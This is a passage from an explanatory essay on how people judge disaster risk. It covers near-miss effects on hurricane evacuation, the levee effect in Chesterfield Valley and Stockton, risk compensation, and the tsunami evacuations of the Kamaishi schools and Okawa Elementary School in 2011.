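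The participants in the second experiment were told the probability, and the near miss still influenced them, which looks more like an error. This evidence is not quite conclusive, because people may reasonably doubt that an official figure applies to their own house. The learning argument also works only if the next storm resembles the earlier ones. A house staying dry through three small surges is very weak evidence about what a 28-foot surge would do to it.

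Dillon and Tinsley think that near misses affect people's sense of danger. Dillon's *Close encounters* proposes that a harmless escape makes the consequences of a hurricane seem milder, while people's estimate of how likely one is stays about the same. In *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (2015), Dillon and Tinsley found that a harmless near miss also made people more optimistic in general, and that this optimism accounted for their weaker precautions. Their willingness to take risks did not change. Someone affected this way could quote the forecast correctly and still not feel the need to leave.

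People's decisions after a near miss depend partly on how they interpret it. A homeowner could describe the same night as "the water reached the step and the house held" or "another foot and we would have lost everything". Dillon, Tinsley and Burns (2014), in *Near‐Misses and Future Disaster Preparedness*, call the first reading resilient and the second vulnerable. People who see a near miss as a disaster that did not happen make riskier decisions afterwards, while people who see it as a disaster that almost happened do not. In the 2015 experiment, participants who read about a near miss with no harm took fewer precautions than those who read about one with obvious harm or about no near miss at all.

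It is less clear whether a frightening description makes people more careful than they would have been anyway. Dillon and colleagues write that it encourages precautions. Sandman, who advises organisations on communicating risk, interprets their results as showing that it only makes people as careful as they would be with no information. If he is right, telling people in New Orleans how close Ivan had come would have done little more than remove some false comfort.

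All these experiments used imaginary storms, so no participant had to leave home or find somewhere to stay. Reinhardt's *Imagining Worse than Reality* compared beliefs about hypothetical hurricanes with the experience of real evacuees and found stronger reactions to the hypothetical ones. The experiments are good evidence that a near miss can make people less cautious, but much weaker evidence of how many people stay home as a result.

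### Experience in studies of real evacuations

Reviews of real evacuations do not find that people with hurricane experience leave less often than newcomers, as they would if near misses had a large and uniform effect. *Hurricane Evacuation Behavior* (Baker, 1991) compared surveys from at least twelve hurricanes between 1961 and 1989, in states from Texas to Massachusetts. The best predictors of leaving were how exposed the area was and what public officials did, while past hurricane experience was a poor predictor.

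*Who Leaves and Who Stays?* (Huang, Lindell and Prater, 2016), the meta-analysis of 49 studies mentioned earlier, found much the same. Its consistent predictors of evacuation also include living in a mobile home and living in a risk area, but not past experience. *Factors Associated with Hurricane Evacuation* (2021), a meta-analysis of 36 later studies, begins by noting that findings on what makes people leave have been inconsistent.

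Different experiences may have opposite effects, which would explain the inconsistency. Many surveys record only whether a person has been through a hurricane, so they group someone who lost a house to Camille with someone who slept through a weak storm and someone who sat in traffic for Ivan. In a hypothetical town, half of the newcomers evacuate. Of 100 longtime residents, 40 have suffered damage and 65% of them (26 people) leave, while 60 have escaped unharmed and 40% of them (24 people) leave. Half of the longtime residents therefore leave too, and a survey would show no effect of experience, although it had changed the behaviour of both groups.

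Studies that distinguish between kinds of experience give some support to this. *Non-evacuation to cyclone shelters and the imperative of implementing disaster-resilient community-based housing*, a study of 362 people on the coast of Bangladesh, found that those who had lost relatives in cyclones were more inclined to obey an evacuation order. Having evacuated unnecessarily seems to matter less than the Ivan story suggests. Dillon describes a study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter of South Carolinians who evacuated for Hurricane Bertha in 1996, only for the storm to hit North Carolina instead. When Hurricane Fran approached later that year, the false alarm played only a minor role in their decisions. This is evidence against a strong cry-wolf effect, at least when the earlier evacuation was not miserable.

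People can also learn from a disaster that happened to someone else. Less than four weeks after Katrina, Hurricane Rita threatened Texas, and more than two million people left the Houston area, many from places that officials had not told to evacuate. Those evacuees blocked the roads for people in more danger, and dozens died during the evacuation. The recent television pictures from New Orleans may not be the only reason so many people left, because Rita was a Category 5 hurricane at the time and was forecast to pass near Houston.

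Better evidence would come from questioning the same people before and after a storm. *Evacuation from Natural Disasters*, a systematic review, found few studies of this kind and found that researchers had examined prior experience less often than other factors. Roxane Cohen Silver, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, reported on PreventionWeb that her team had studied Hurricane Irma this way in 2017, surveying more than 1,600 Floridians in the 60 hours before landfall and again some weeks later. In the first analyses, people's own sense of risk was the strongest predictor of leaving, but for some people it did not match the official map of the most dangerous areas.

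### Helene and Milton, 2024

Two hurricanes that struck Florida two weeks apart in 2024 show how quickly a new experience can change people's response to a storm. Residents of Tampa Bay had reason to feel lucky, because Hurricane Ian, which forecasters had at one stage expected to strike near them in 2022, came ashore well to the south. Then in late September 2024 Hurricane Helene passed offshore, and its surge flooded thousands of homes around the bay. When Hurricane Milton headed for the same coast in October, by most accounts far more people left.

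This order of events fits the results of the near-miss experiments, but it does not prove that Helene caused the difference. Milton's forecast track ran close to Tampa Bay, whereas Helene's centre was always going to pass far out to sea. Milton also reached Category 5 over the Gulf, and officials spoke about it in much starker terms.

Helene did its worst damage in the mountains of western North Carolina, hundreds of miles from where it came ashore. Forecasters there warned of flooding on the scale of 1916, the worst on record in Asheville, and the river through the city rose more than a foot above the 1916 mark. Hardly anyone alive could remember that flood. Many people in the mountains had no disaster or near miss of that size to judge by, and some had moved there partly to get away from hurricanes.

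Milton came ashore south of Tampa Bay, and its winds pushed water out of the bay. Many evacuees returned to homes that the surge had not reached, and could conclude either that they had been lucky or that they had wasted money by leaving.

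## Levees: how protection can increase losses

A levee, an embankment that keeps a river or the sea off low ground, can give a whole town false confidence for decades. According to the Infrastructure Report Card's *Levees* (2025), 23 million Americans live and work behind levees, along with $2 trillion of property. Nobody has assessed the risk to the people behind nearly two-thirds of those levees.

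The levee effect, also called the "safe development paradox", is the growth of building and confidence behind flood defences, which raises losses when the defences fail. The idea goes back to the geographer Gilbert White, whose dissertation, *Human Adjustment to Floods*, was published as a book in 1945. The Natural Hazards Center, which White founded, quotes his remark that floods are acts of God but flood losses are "largely acts of man". According to the magazine *Resources*, a group under White at the University of Chicago found in the late 1950s that average annual flood losses had kept rising despite $4 billion spent on flood control since 1936. The rising losses alone did not prove White right, since the country had also become richer and had more to lose. By 1995, geographers had added other objections, including that levees often worsen flooding elsewhere (Tobin, *The Levee Love Affair*,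 1995).

The Chesterfield Valley, part of the Missouri River floodplain near St. Louis, shows the effect on a small scale. The valley had not flooded since 1935, and St. Louis Public Radio (2013) reports that few people thought a flood like the one in 1993 could happen. On the night of 30 July 1993, the river broke through the Monarch levee and covered 4,000 acres with 6 to 15 feet of water. Riverfront Times' *After the Deluge* gives damage estimates from $250 million to more than $500 million. Engineers then raised the levee by three to six feet, from a 100-year to a 500-year standard, according to a marker transcribed in the Historical Marker Database. The valley had 240 businesses before the flood and more than 900 by 2013.

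### The arithmetic of a higher levee

A 100-year levee should hold back any flood up to the 100-year size. If the years are independent, the chance of at least one flood above a levee's standard of T years, over a period of n years, is

**1 − (1 − 1/T)ⁿ**

With T = 100 and n = 30, this gives the 26% chance over a 30-year mortgage mentioned earlier.

| Levee standard | Chance in 1 year | In 30 years | In 70 years |
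|---|---|---|---|
| 100-year | 1% | 26% | 51% |
| 200-year | 0.5% | 14% | 30% |
| 500-year | 0.2% | 6% | 13% |

These figures are based on the optimistic assumptions that the levee never fails in a smaller flood and that engineers have correctly estimated the size of rare floods. Ludy and Kondolf (2012), in *Flood risk perception in lands "protected" by 100-year levees*, point out that earthquakes and sinking ground can breach a levee, and that new data usually lead engineers to raise their estimate of the 100-year flood.

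Expected annual loss is the yearly chance of a flood, multiplied by the value of the exposed property and the share of it a flood would destroy. Chesterfield's higher levee cut the yearly chance from 1% to 0.2%. If the share destroyed stays the same, expected loss exceeds its earlier level once the value of the exposed property has grown more than fivefold.

St. Louis Public Radio's *Monarch levee transformed Chesterfield Valley* (2013) reports that the valley's assessed value for tax was $18.5 million in January 1994, after a 25% fall, and just under $197 million in 2013. The value before the flood was therefore about $24.7 million. Multiplying assessed value by the annual chance of a flood gives an expected loss of $247,000 a year before the flood (1% of $24.7 million) and $394,000 a year in 2013 with the higher levee (0.2% of $197 million). That is a rise of about 60%, but US consumer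 prices rose by about the same amount over those 20 years. In real terms, expected loss stayed roughly the same, because the property's value grew about fivefold while the chance of a flood fell fivefold.

The result is rough. Assessed value is far below what a flood can destroy (the 1993 damage was at least ten times the valley's total assessed value), so only the ratio between the two dates is meaningful. Missouri also assesses shops at a higher fraction of their market value than farmland, which exaggerates the growth. On the other hand, the 2013 figure omits two new outlet malls, one of them a $150 million investment, and a flood that overtopped the higher levee would probably be deeper and destroy a larger share of the property. The pattern of losses has clearly changed, since the valley should flood a fifth as often but lose at least five times as much in each flood.

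### More building behind the levee

Federal rules can explain some of this growth without any appeal to psychology. Under the US National Flood Insurance Program, land behind a certified 100-year levee is officially outside the floodplain. Buyers there can get a federally backed mortgage without flood insurance, and builders do not have to raise houses above the expected water level. Even a developer who fully understood the risk would find the land cheaper to build on. St. Louis Magazine's *How Chesterfield Valley went from underwater to under contract* reports that new projects in Chesterfield could begin only after the federal government recertified the levee. A special tax district raised $72.3 million for the levee and other public works.

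Georgic and Klaiber (2022), in *A Flood of Construction*, estimate that new levees raised the rate of house building by more than 50% compared with areas without them. The effect weakened over time but lasted for decades. Ding, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains*, used about 70 years of land-use data and thousands of US levee systems to show that after a levee was built, urban growth behind it accelerated more than growth in the surrounding county. Some counties showed the opposite pattern, and the researchers think that regulation has gradually reversed the overall effect.

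Development can also prompt levee building, because officials want to protect places that are about to grow. *Livin' Large With Levees* (Montz and Tobin, 2008) describes how Yuba County, California, permitted new residential areas on flood-prone land before it had certified levees. Georgic and Klaiber partly address this problem by comparing changes over time in places with and without new levees, but their method does not account for levees that officials built because they expected growth.

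Even taken at face value, a 50% increase in building is too small to cancel the protection from a typical new levee. Suppose a district has 100 houses, floods once in ten years on average, and would gain another 100 houses in 30 years without a levee. An average of 20 houses a year would then flood. A 100-year levee that raised new building by half would bring the total to 250 houses but cut the average to 2.5 a year. Chesterfield fared much worse because its property grew far faster and because it already had a 100-year levee, so raising it removed much less risk.

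National figures also suggest that growth on floodplains is not inevitable. ASFPM's *The US Is Finally Curbing Floodplain Development, Research Shows* reports on a survey that found less floodplain construction between 2001 and 2019 than many experts had assumed. In Florida, Udel writes in a University of Miami summary, 21% of new housing went into floodplains, compared with the 40% expected if it had been spread evenly over the land. But a survey that relies on the official maps will miss building behind certified levees, because those maps treat that land as outside the floodplain. The maps may also create their own levee effect. *The safe development paradox of the United States regulatory floodplain* found that 24% of the country's developed land in 2019 lay immediately beside the mapped floodplain, where the rules no longer apply but floods may still reach.

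### What residents believe about the risk

Ludy and Kondolf surveyed Spanos Park West, a subdivision in Stockton, California, built between 2000 and 2004. Most of the land is below sea level, behind a 100-year levee. They chose the subdivision partly because its residents were well educated and the danger should have been obvious.

Of the 114 households that replied, 59% called their flood risk low and 6% said they had none. Only three people correctly defined a "100-year flood", and a common answer was that a major flood comes once every 100 years. Most respondents thought a flood was about as likely as a house fire, but over a 30-year mortgage the chance of a fire is about 4%, compared with 26% for a flood larger than the levee's standard. This comparison is better evidence that they underestimated the risk than the answer "low", since a 1% chance in a year is low by many standards.

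Few of these residents had received a warning, so most had not rejected one. Sixty percent said nobody had informed them of the risk, and only 6% had heard about it from an estate agent. Two had asked an agent whether the house was in a floodplain and been told "no", which was officially correct. Several wrote that the area was safe because the federal emergency agency, FEMA, did not count it as floodplain. This looks much more like trust in an official classification than normalcy bias.

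The survey does not establish that the levee made people less worried, because it had no comparison group living without a levee. Only 23% of the households that received a questionnaire answered it. Of the respondents, 20% had bought flood insurance, compared with about 1% nationally outside the official floodplain, so by that standard they were unusually careful.

In Chesterfield, people seem to have taken reassurance from each other's investments. A lawyer for the levee district said that other businesses became willing to build in the valley when they saw that Walmart and a large developer were. Joe Schifano, who helped run a pet-care business there, trusted that nobody would spend so much on the area without being confident that it would stay dry. But those investors were themselves relying partly on the levee, so their presence was weaker evidence of safety than it appeared. At a tenth-anniversary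 celebration, the county executive, Buzz Westfall, said, "I don't think it'll ever flood again" (Wicai 2003). The levee district's lawyer, however, said that another flood would come eventually.

### Losing the experience of small floods

A levee stops the frequent small floods that would otherwise remind people of the river. *Socio-hydrology* (Di Baldassarre, Viglione and colleagues, 2013) includes this effect in a mathematical model of an imaginary town. The model tracks flood damage, the town's size, its distance from the river, the height of its levees and its residents' awareness of risk. After a flood, the town raises its levees if the damage exceeded the cost of raising them and it can still afford to. Otherwise it may move away from the river. Higher levees also confine the river, which raises the water level during floods.

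Awareness, M, follows a simple rule. Each flood adds a shock S, which is larger when the damage is larger. Between floods, awareness fades at a rate proportional to its current level:

**dM/dt = −μM**

Here μ is the rate of forgetting. If, for illustration, awareness halves every ten years, then in a town that floods once a decade it never falls below half its level just after a flood. Behind a levee, it falls to an eighth of that level after 30 years without a flood, and to about a thousandth after 100. In the model, a decision to raise the levees can also reduce the shock, because people feel that the problem is solved. The town then floods less and less often, but the rare floods that do occur are catastrophic.

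This shows that the explanation is consistent, but not that real towns forget at such a rate, because the researchers assumed the forgetting. They did have some evidence for linking awareness to experience. In interviews with 400 people in flood-prone areas, 90% said they were aware of the risk mainly because of past floods, and only 5% mentioned official information.

*The interplay between structural flood protection, population density, and flood mortality* (Ferdous, Di Baldassarre and colleagues, 2020) looks for evidence that levees can increase losses along the Jamuna River in Bangladesh, which has had a levee on its right bank since the 1960s and none on its left. In one pair of districts, population density had grown by 22 people per square kilometre a year on the protected side and by 10 on the other. In the record flood of 2017, 3 people per 100,000 died in the protected rural area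 and 1 per 100,000 in the unprotected one. In two towns on the right bank, the death rate was 2 per 100,000 behind the stronger levee and 1 per 100,000 behind the weaker one.

The difference in deaths is weak evidence. The rates amount to roughly three deaths among about 111,000 people in the protected rural area and one or two among about 146,000 in the unprotected one, a difference that a single capsized boat could explain. Ferdous and colleagues advise caution, and they did not measure whether people behind the levee were less prepared. Their evidence that population grew faster there is stronger, although migration and a shortage of other land may explain some of the growth.

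Ludy and Kondolf suggest posting expected flood depths in new subdivisions to make up for residents' lack of flood experience. Schifano's business in Chesterfield already had a plaque above the entrance marking the 1993 flood's height of 12 feet 4 inches. Schifano, who was a small child during that flood, was not worried when customers asked what would happen if it flooded again.

### Risk compensation

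Risk compensation means taking more risk because a safety measure makes one feel protected, as when a resident cancels flood insurance because of a new levee. The best-known study of it, the economist Sam Peltzman's *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), examined US rules of the 1960s that required seat belts, padded dashboards and other safety features in cars. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20% higher without these features. Peltzman projected death rates from the years before the rules and found that actual deaths afterwards were about as high as projected. He concluded that drivers had offset virtually the whole benefit by driving more dangerously. His figures over time suggested that fewer people died inside cars but more pedestrians were killed, as one would expect if protected drivers took more risks.

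Later researchers mostly found that riskier driving offset only part of the rules' benefit, or none of it. Robert Crandall and John Graham (1984) found signs of riskier driving but concluded that the rules had saved lives overall. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) studied state laws that made seat belts compulsory. They found that belt use reduced deaths among people in cars, though by less than the government had predicted, and they found no significant rise in deaths among pedestrians and cyclists. Their study is a better test than Peltzman's projection because they could compare states that passed laws at different times, while his projection depended on a forecast of deaths without the rules.

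The car studies are only a loose guide to levees. Drivers can offset the benefit of a seat belt only by driving differently, and they have a strong reason not to crash. Behind a levee, most of the added exposure comes from newcomers over decades, and other people often share the cost of flood losses through disaster relief. The offset can therefore be much larger without anyone becoming reckless. In the Chesterfield calculation, growth in exposed property offset close to 100% of the reduction in expected property loss, although some of that growth would have happened with the old levee.

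### When protection still pays

Levees also have benefits to weigh against expected losses. According to Urban Review STL's *Monarch Levee Protected The Chesterfield Valley* (2016), Chesterfield Valley had an estimated 15,000 jobs in 2013 on land that had mostly been fields, and the Monarch levee was not in danger in the winter flood of 2015–16, when rivers threatened to overtop 19 federal levees around St. Louis. In Bangladesh, the protected areas had less damage in ordinary years and more economic growth. UC Davis' *Behind the Levee* describes a district on the Mississippi River system where levees prevented $51 million of damage a year, even though they raised the risk for a third of the homes behind them.

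A levee is worth building if the losses it prevents on existing property, plus the net gain from new development, exceed its cost and the harm it does elsewhere. The value of the new buildings overstates that gain, because a mall in the valley might otherwise have been built on a hill a few miles away, and because the new buildings' expected flood losses must be subtracted. The harm elsewhere can be substantial. Robert Criss, a geologist at Washington University in St. Louis, blames rising floods on building in floodplains and on levees that narrow the river. He called Chesterfield's rebuilding "an absurd response to flooding".

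The case for a levee is therefore strongest around a town that is already built up, where there is much to protect and little room for growth. It is weaker where the levee mainly opens farmland to developers, unless planning rules limit what they build. The size of the improvement matters too. California now requires a 200-year standard for planning in place of the 100-year one. This halves the yearly chance of a flood, so a doubling of exposed property would cancel the reduction in expected losses.

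The number of deaths depends on the kind of buildings behind a levee as much as on their value. Chesterfield's levee broke on a Friday night, after most businesses had taken precautions, and the water rose fairly slowly as it spread across a valley where few people lived. In the Stockton subdivision, water from a breach would arrive suddenly among more than a thousand homes, probably in winter, when the water is cold enough to kill a person in less than an hour.

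## The 2011 tsunami in Japan: the Kamaishi schools and the limits of memory

At 2:46 p.m. on 11 March 2011, the largest earthquake recorded in Japan struck off Tohoku, the north-eastern part of the main island. About 20,000 people died or went missing, most of them in the tsunami that followed. Large tsunamis had hit the region's Sanriku coast in 1896 and 1933, so towns there had built sea walls, published flood maps and held yearly drills.

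The tsunami killed about 1,000 of the roughly 40,000 people in Kamaishi, a coastal steel town, but nearly all its schoolchildren survived. In Unosumai, a district in the north of the town, pupils from two schools reached high ground, while about 200 people died in a public building called a disaster prevention centre. People in both groups had set out for safety soon after the earthquake, but they went to different places.

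### What residents were told

The Japan Meteorological Agency issues its first tsunami warning about three minutes after an earthquake. To work that fast in 2011, it estimated the magnitude from shaking with periods of up to about five seconds. According to the agency's *Lessons learned from the tsunami disaster* (2013), such shaking is almost the same in a giant earthquake as in a large one. The quick estimate was 7.9, but the true magnitude was 9.0, so the earthquake released about 45 times as much energy as the estimate implied. Forecasters had little reason to doubt their figure, because researchers expected an earthquake of magnitude 7 to 8 in that area.

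At 2:50 the agency forecast waves of 6 metres in Miyagi Prefecture and 3 metres in Iwate Prefecture, which includes Kamaishi. At about 3:10 a buoy 10 km off Kamaishi recorded a rapid rise in sea level. The agency raised the Iwate forecast to 6 metres at 3:14 and to more than 10 metres at 3:30.

The corrections came too late for Unosumai. The earthquake had cut the power, and after 3:14 the city's loudspeakers warned of a "high tsunami" without giving a height. At about 3:16 people saw the sea coming over the wall. According to the City of Kamaishi's inquiry report (2014), the wall was 6.4 metres high and the water reached 11 to 15 metres. Both forecasts issued before the water arrived were therefore lower than the wall. Survivors and bereaved families told the inquiry that some people had felt safe for this reason. Their belief in an official forecast is enough to explain their confidence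 without assuming a bias.

The previous year, on 28 February 2010, the agency had forecast a 3-metre tsunami for the same coast after an earthquake in Chile, but the highest wave measured in Japan was about 1.2 metres. The Cabinet Office's *Emergency Survey of Residents* found that 37.5% of people in areas told to evacuate did so. More than half of those who stayed thought they were on ground too high to flood. Many were probably right, because officials had drawn the evacuation zones for much larger tsunamis, some 10 metres high.

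In *The Great East Japan Earthquake and Future Tsunami Evacuation*, Yoshiaki Kawata blames that false alarm for normalcy bias among officials in 2011. The psychologist Katsuya Yamori has criticised this kind of explanation. Kawata also cites a government survey in which 38.6% of residents who knew of the 3-metre forecast expected a smaller wave. Waves on this coast had been lower than forecast for more than a decade, so residents had some reason to expect the same again, but they were wrong to apply that record to an earthquake far larger than the earlier ones.

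### Katada's lessons

Toshitaka Katada, a disaster researcher at Gunma University, surveyed people on the Sanriku coast in 2003. He wrote in the magazine Wedge (2011) that they knew more about tsunamis than most Japanese people, but that sea walls and repeated warnings of tiny waves had made them complacent. Kamaishi agreed to work with him in 2004. His talks for adults attracted few people, mostly those already concerned, so he turned to the schools. Teachers were lukewarm until the head of the board of education, who had lived through the 1933 tsunami, closed every school for an afternoon so the teachers could attend a seminar.

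The lessons began in 2006, when Katada's team asked children what they would do if a big earthquake struck while they were home alone. Most said they would call their mother or wait for their parents. The children took their answers home with a note asking their parents whether their child would survive the next tsunami. Parents and children then made evacuation maps together, and pupils calculated in maths lessons how long a wave would take to reach their houses. Elementary schools spent 5 to 15 hours a year on the subject.

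Katada taught three rules:

- **Do not trust the assumed scenario.** A hazard map shows the flood from one imagined tsunami, and the next may be bigger.
- **Do your best in the situation you are in.** Keep going to a safer place if you can reach one.
- **Lead the evacuation.** Other people are more likely to leave if they see someone leaving.

In the Protective Action Decision Model, a pupil who follows the third rule is a social cue for everyone else. *The School Education to Improve the Disaster Response Capacity* (Katada and Kanai, 2016) contrasts this "attitude-oriented" teaching with lessons that frighten children or only give them facts.

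Katada also taught *tsunami tendenko*, a Sanriku saying that means people should flee separately without looking for their families. This avoids the usual delay while families gather, but parents will follow the advice only if they are confident that their children are already fleeing. Katada therefore told pupils to promise their parents that they would flee.

### The flight from Unosumai

Kamaishi-Higashi Junior High School, with 222 pupils, and Unosumai Elementary School, with 361, stood side by side about 1 km from the sea. Sankei News' *Miracles of Kamaishi as a result of following 'Three principles of evacuation'* (2011) reports that both schools were outside the expected flood zone, as was the disaster prevention centre.

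| Time | Latest forecast for Iwate | The two schools | The disaster prevention centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2:46 | 3 m (at 2:50) | Older pupils run out; younger ones go up to the third floor | Neighbourhood leaders tell residents to go to the centre |
| About 3:00 | 3 m | Younger pupils follow the older ones | Residents arrive on foot, without hurrying |
| About 3:15 | 6 m (at 3:14) | Both schools are at the first refuge or leaving it | Some people are still sitting on benches outside |
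| From 3:16 | 6 m | Pupils run further uphill | People rush inside; the water rises almost to the second-floor ceiling |
| 3:30 | More than 10 m | Pupils are on high ground | The tsunami has already struck |

Toriyabe (2018) describes the schools' escape in detail in *The Miracle and Tragedy of Kamaishi*. The power cut had silenced the junior high school's loudspeakers, and before the deputy head could give an order, members of the football club were running and shouting that a tsunami was coming. Other pupils gathered outside, and teachers told them to follow. At the elementary school, where pupils had gone up to the third floor, a teacher saw the older pupils leaving and ordered the younger ones out too. The two schools had practised evacuating together.

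They went to a group home for the elderly, their designated refuge, and counted everyone. The deputy head thought the water would not come that far. But part of the cliff behind the building had collapsed, and pupils worried that an aftershock would bring down more. They set off for a care home further uphill, the older pupils leading younger ones by the hand. On the way, the deputy head heard booming and saw the tsunami carrying houses towards them. Everyone ran on up a steeper road to a stonemason's yard. The water stopped at about the care home.

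Staff at the group home had seen the children leave and moved their residents from the first floor to the third. All of them survived, although the tsunami flooded the first floor. At the elementary school, it left a car wedged in the third floor, where the younger pupils had first taken shelter.

### How much the lessons mattered

The younger children had first sheltered on the third floor of their school, which is strong evidence that the older pupils' example saved lives. Without that example, several hundred children might have stayed in the building. Joint drills made it easier to follow, but it also helped that the two schools happened to be next door to each other.

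The terrain also helped. Katada said the hills behind the schools were too steep for a group to climb, so they had chosen a road that climbed slowly. The road let the pupils keep moving higher as conditions changed. They left the first refuge because the cliff was crumbling, and it is not clear that they would have gone on otherwise.

Teachers gave orders at both schools, although popular accounts sometimes give the children all the credit. Not all the teaching began with Katada. *The Tsunami History and Disaster Prevention Learned by the Children who Survived the Disaster* (Morimoto and Tsuchiya, 2017) describes lessons on local tsunami history that Morimoto and colleagues had developed at the junior high school and at another where Morimoto had taught earlier.

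Across Kamaishi, 99.8% of about 2,900 elementary and junior high pupils survived. The five who died included children who were off school sick and a girl who had gone to help an elderly neighbour, as her lessons had encouraged. An aftershock toppled a chest of drawers onto the girl while she waited for the neighbour to get ready.

The survival rate looks less exceptional beside that of Kesennuma, a city further south. *Lesson 1: 70% of the Victims Were Aged 60 or Over* reports that no child in the care of a school or nursery died there, and that people under 20 made up 45 of the city's 1,243 victims. The same share of Kamaishi's roughly 1,000 deaths would be 36. If those 36 deaths were spread evenly by age, about 16 would be in the nine years of elementary and junior high school. By this rough comparison, Kamaishi lost about 11 fewer pupils than expected. Pupils' deaths at a single flooded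 school would have erased that difference, so the comparison cannot show how well the whole programme worked.

Kamaishi Elementary School, in the town centre, gives better evidence because about 70% of its pupils had already gone home and had no teacher to direct them. All survived. One boy helped his grandmother escape, and others left an official refuge for higher ground when they saw the force of the water. Kato (2024), the school's head at the time, rejects the word "miracle" in *Not a Miracle: The Path of Kamaishi Elementary School*. Katada told the Government of Japan (2013) that he had also been reluctant to use it, because five children had died.

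### The disaster prevention centre

The centre was a two-storey building 1.2 km from the sea and only 4.3 metres above sea level. Kamaishi's inquiry estimates that 241 people sheltered there and 34 survived. The estimate may be too high because it includes nearby residents who died and were not known to have been elsewhere. The city had previously put the number sheltering there at 163, including the same 34 survivors.

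Officials originally planned to replace some old civic offices and add a fire station. They called the building a "disaster prevention centre" because the name made it easier to finance with public borrowing. They also considered applying for a grant to build a tsunami refuge, but the site did not qualify because it was outside the prefecture's predicted flood area. They left out a staircase to the upper roof to save money.

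The official tsunami refuges were on higher ground, including a shrine about 550 metres away. But the organisers of neighbourhood drills wanted more people to take part, and residents complained about standing in the cold. With the city's agreement, one group of neighbourhoods began holding its drills in the centre. On 3 March 2011, eight days before the tsunami, 101 people took part there. A year earlier, the official who managed the building had asked colleagues by email whether it should take people in, since a very large tsunami would force them to flee again, but nobody followed this up.

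On 11 March, many people went where they had practised going. One survivor knew the shrine was the official refuge, but felt safe at the centre because everyone was together there. Another thought people should go to high ground in a big tsunami, but went along with the people he was with. They had taken the earthquake seriously rather than assuming that life would go on as normal, and had left home while there was still time to reach a hill.

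The inquiry concluded that the deaths were avoidable and that the city bore heavy responsibility. In 2017, however, the Morioka District Court rejected claims from two families. It ruled that the city had publicised the correct refuges and had no duty to say that the centre was not one of them. It also ruled that the head of the kindergarten next door could not have foreseen the flood from a forecast of a 3-metre tsunami. One family appealed and settled with the city in 2018.

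### Okawa Elementary School

At Okawa Elementary School in Ishinomaki, Miyagi Prefecture, 74 of 108 pupils died, along with 10 of the 11 staff who were there. The school stood beside the Kitakami River, about 4 km from the sea. Staff kept the children in the playground for most of the roughly 50 minutes between the earthquake and the tsunami, then led them towards a slightly higher spot by the river bridge. The tsunami hit them on the way. A few people survived on the hill behind the school.

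The City of Ishinomaki's *Analysis of Actions on the Day* finds that teachers probably heard a loudspeaker announcement of a major tsunami warning, with instructions to stay away from the coast and riverbanks. The announcement did not include the forecast height of 6 metres or the expected arrival time of 3:00. The school's use as a shelter during the 2010 warning may also have been reassuring. According to the University of Tsukuba's *APEC 2012 Sample Readings from Newspaper in English*, the city's manual instructed schools to go to higher ground but let each one choose where.

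The Sendai District Court ruled in 2016 that teachers should have foreseen the tsunami once a city vehicle drove past with a warning, about seven minutes before the water arrived, and taken the children up the hill. In 2018 the Sendai High Court found that the school and the city had also been negligent before the earthquake, because they had failed to name a safe refuge in the school's emergency plan. The school was outside the mapped flood zone, but the court held that those responsible for children should have examined the map critically. It ordered the city and prefecture to pay about ¥1.4 billion, and the Supreme Court let the judgment stand in 2019. The High Court thus expected schools to follow something close to Katada's first rule, whereas the Morioka court had accepted the official prediction as a reason for not foreseeing the flood.

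Thinking carefully about a danger can use up the time needed to escape it. Takubo, Sugiura and colleagues (2024), in *A Risk-Scrutinizing Attitude is Independent of Risk-Sensitive Attitude*, asked 1,200 people online whether they would evacuate in 40 earthquake scenarios. They found that a tendency to scrutinise information about risk was separate from sensitivity to risk, and they think this scrutiny may delay protective action. This fits the World Trade Center surveys, in which people who sought more information left later.

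### What people remembered

The 1896 tsunami killed 4,041 of Kamaishi's 6,529 residents, or 62%. The town's death rate in 2011 was about 2.5%, but memory explains only part of the drop. The 1896 waves came in the evening after weak shaking, without any official warning, whereas the 2011 earthquake was violent and struck in daylight. To isolate the effect of memory, researchers would have to compare villages with the same water depth and lead time but different histories.

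Some memories made people less cautious. In the Cabinet Office's *Village Interviews on Evacuation* (2012), residents described neighbours who died because they thought they were safe, as the 1960 tsunami from Chile had not reached their homes. They also described people who had no car, got stuck in traffic or stayed to help others. Six volunteer firefighters died trying to rescue one bedridden person.

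In Unosumai, the historical record was more accurate than the prefecture's computer simulation. The disaster prevention centre was just inside the area flooded in 1896 but outside the area the simulation predicted would flood. When a resident raised the earlier floods at a meeting in 2007, an official replied that the simulation showed the site should be all right. There were no local stories of serious damage around the site, so local memory added little to the objection.

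Hundreds of stone markers along the coast commemorate past tsunamis. The best known, in the hamlet of Aneyoshi, bears a warning not to build below it. Residents obeyed, and in 2011 the water stopped below the stone and spared their houses. Aneyoshi is famous because its stone worked, so it is not good evidence of how well such stones work in general. This one seems to have worked because people had already followed its advice about where to live, so their homes were safe even if nobody thought of the stone on the day.

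People in Unosumai also built on higher ground after 1933, but according to Kamaishi's inquiry, houses spread back across the low ground because land was scarce and living there was convenient. A railway station opened in 1939 and a road tunnel in 1969, which encouraged more building. The sea wall was built after the 1960 tsunami, but nobody built a floodgate at the river mouth.

### Warnings after 2011

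The Japan Meteorological Agency introduced a new warning system in March 2013. When an earthquake is too large to measure quickly, forecasters now assume the worst case for that area and describe the expected tsunami as "huge" or "high" instead of giving a height. They add figures about 15 minutes later, once they have better data. They also withhold measurements of small early waves while a serious warning is in force. In 2011 the agency had announced a first wave of 0.2 metres in one place, which may have persuaded some people that the danger was minor.

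The agency also reduced its eight height categories to five and now announces the top of each range, so it forecasts a wave expected to be over 1 metre and up to 3 metres as "3 m". This makes a fatal underestimate less likely, but most waves will be lower than the announced figure.

In January 2024, a magnitude 7.6 earthquake on the Noto Peninsula led to the first major tsunami warning since 2011. A presenter on NHK, the public broadcaster, shouted at viewers to flee and told them to remember 2011. Because waves reached some places within minutes, people there had to treat the shaking itself as the warning. Collapsing buildings caused most of the deaths, so the small number of drownings is weak evidence of how well residents responded.

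Japan had much more time after the magnitude 8.8 earthquake off Kamchatka, Russia, in July 2025. Officials told about two million people to evacuate, though not all of them necessarily left. The forecast was 3 metres, and the highest waves were about 1.3 metres. The forecast was correct by the agency's definition, but it may have looked like another false alarm to someone who had spent a hot day on a hillside.

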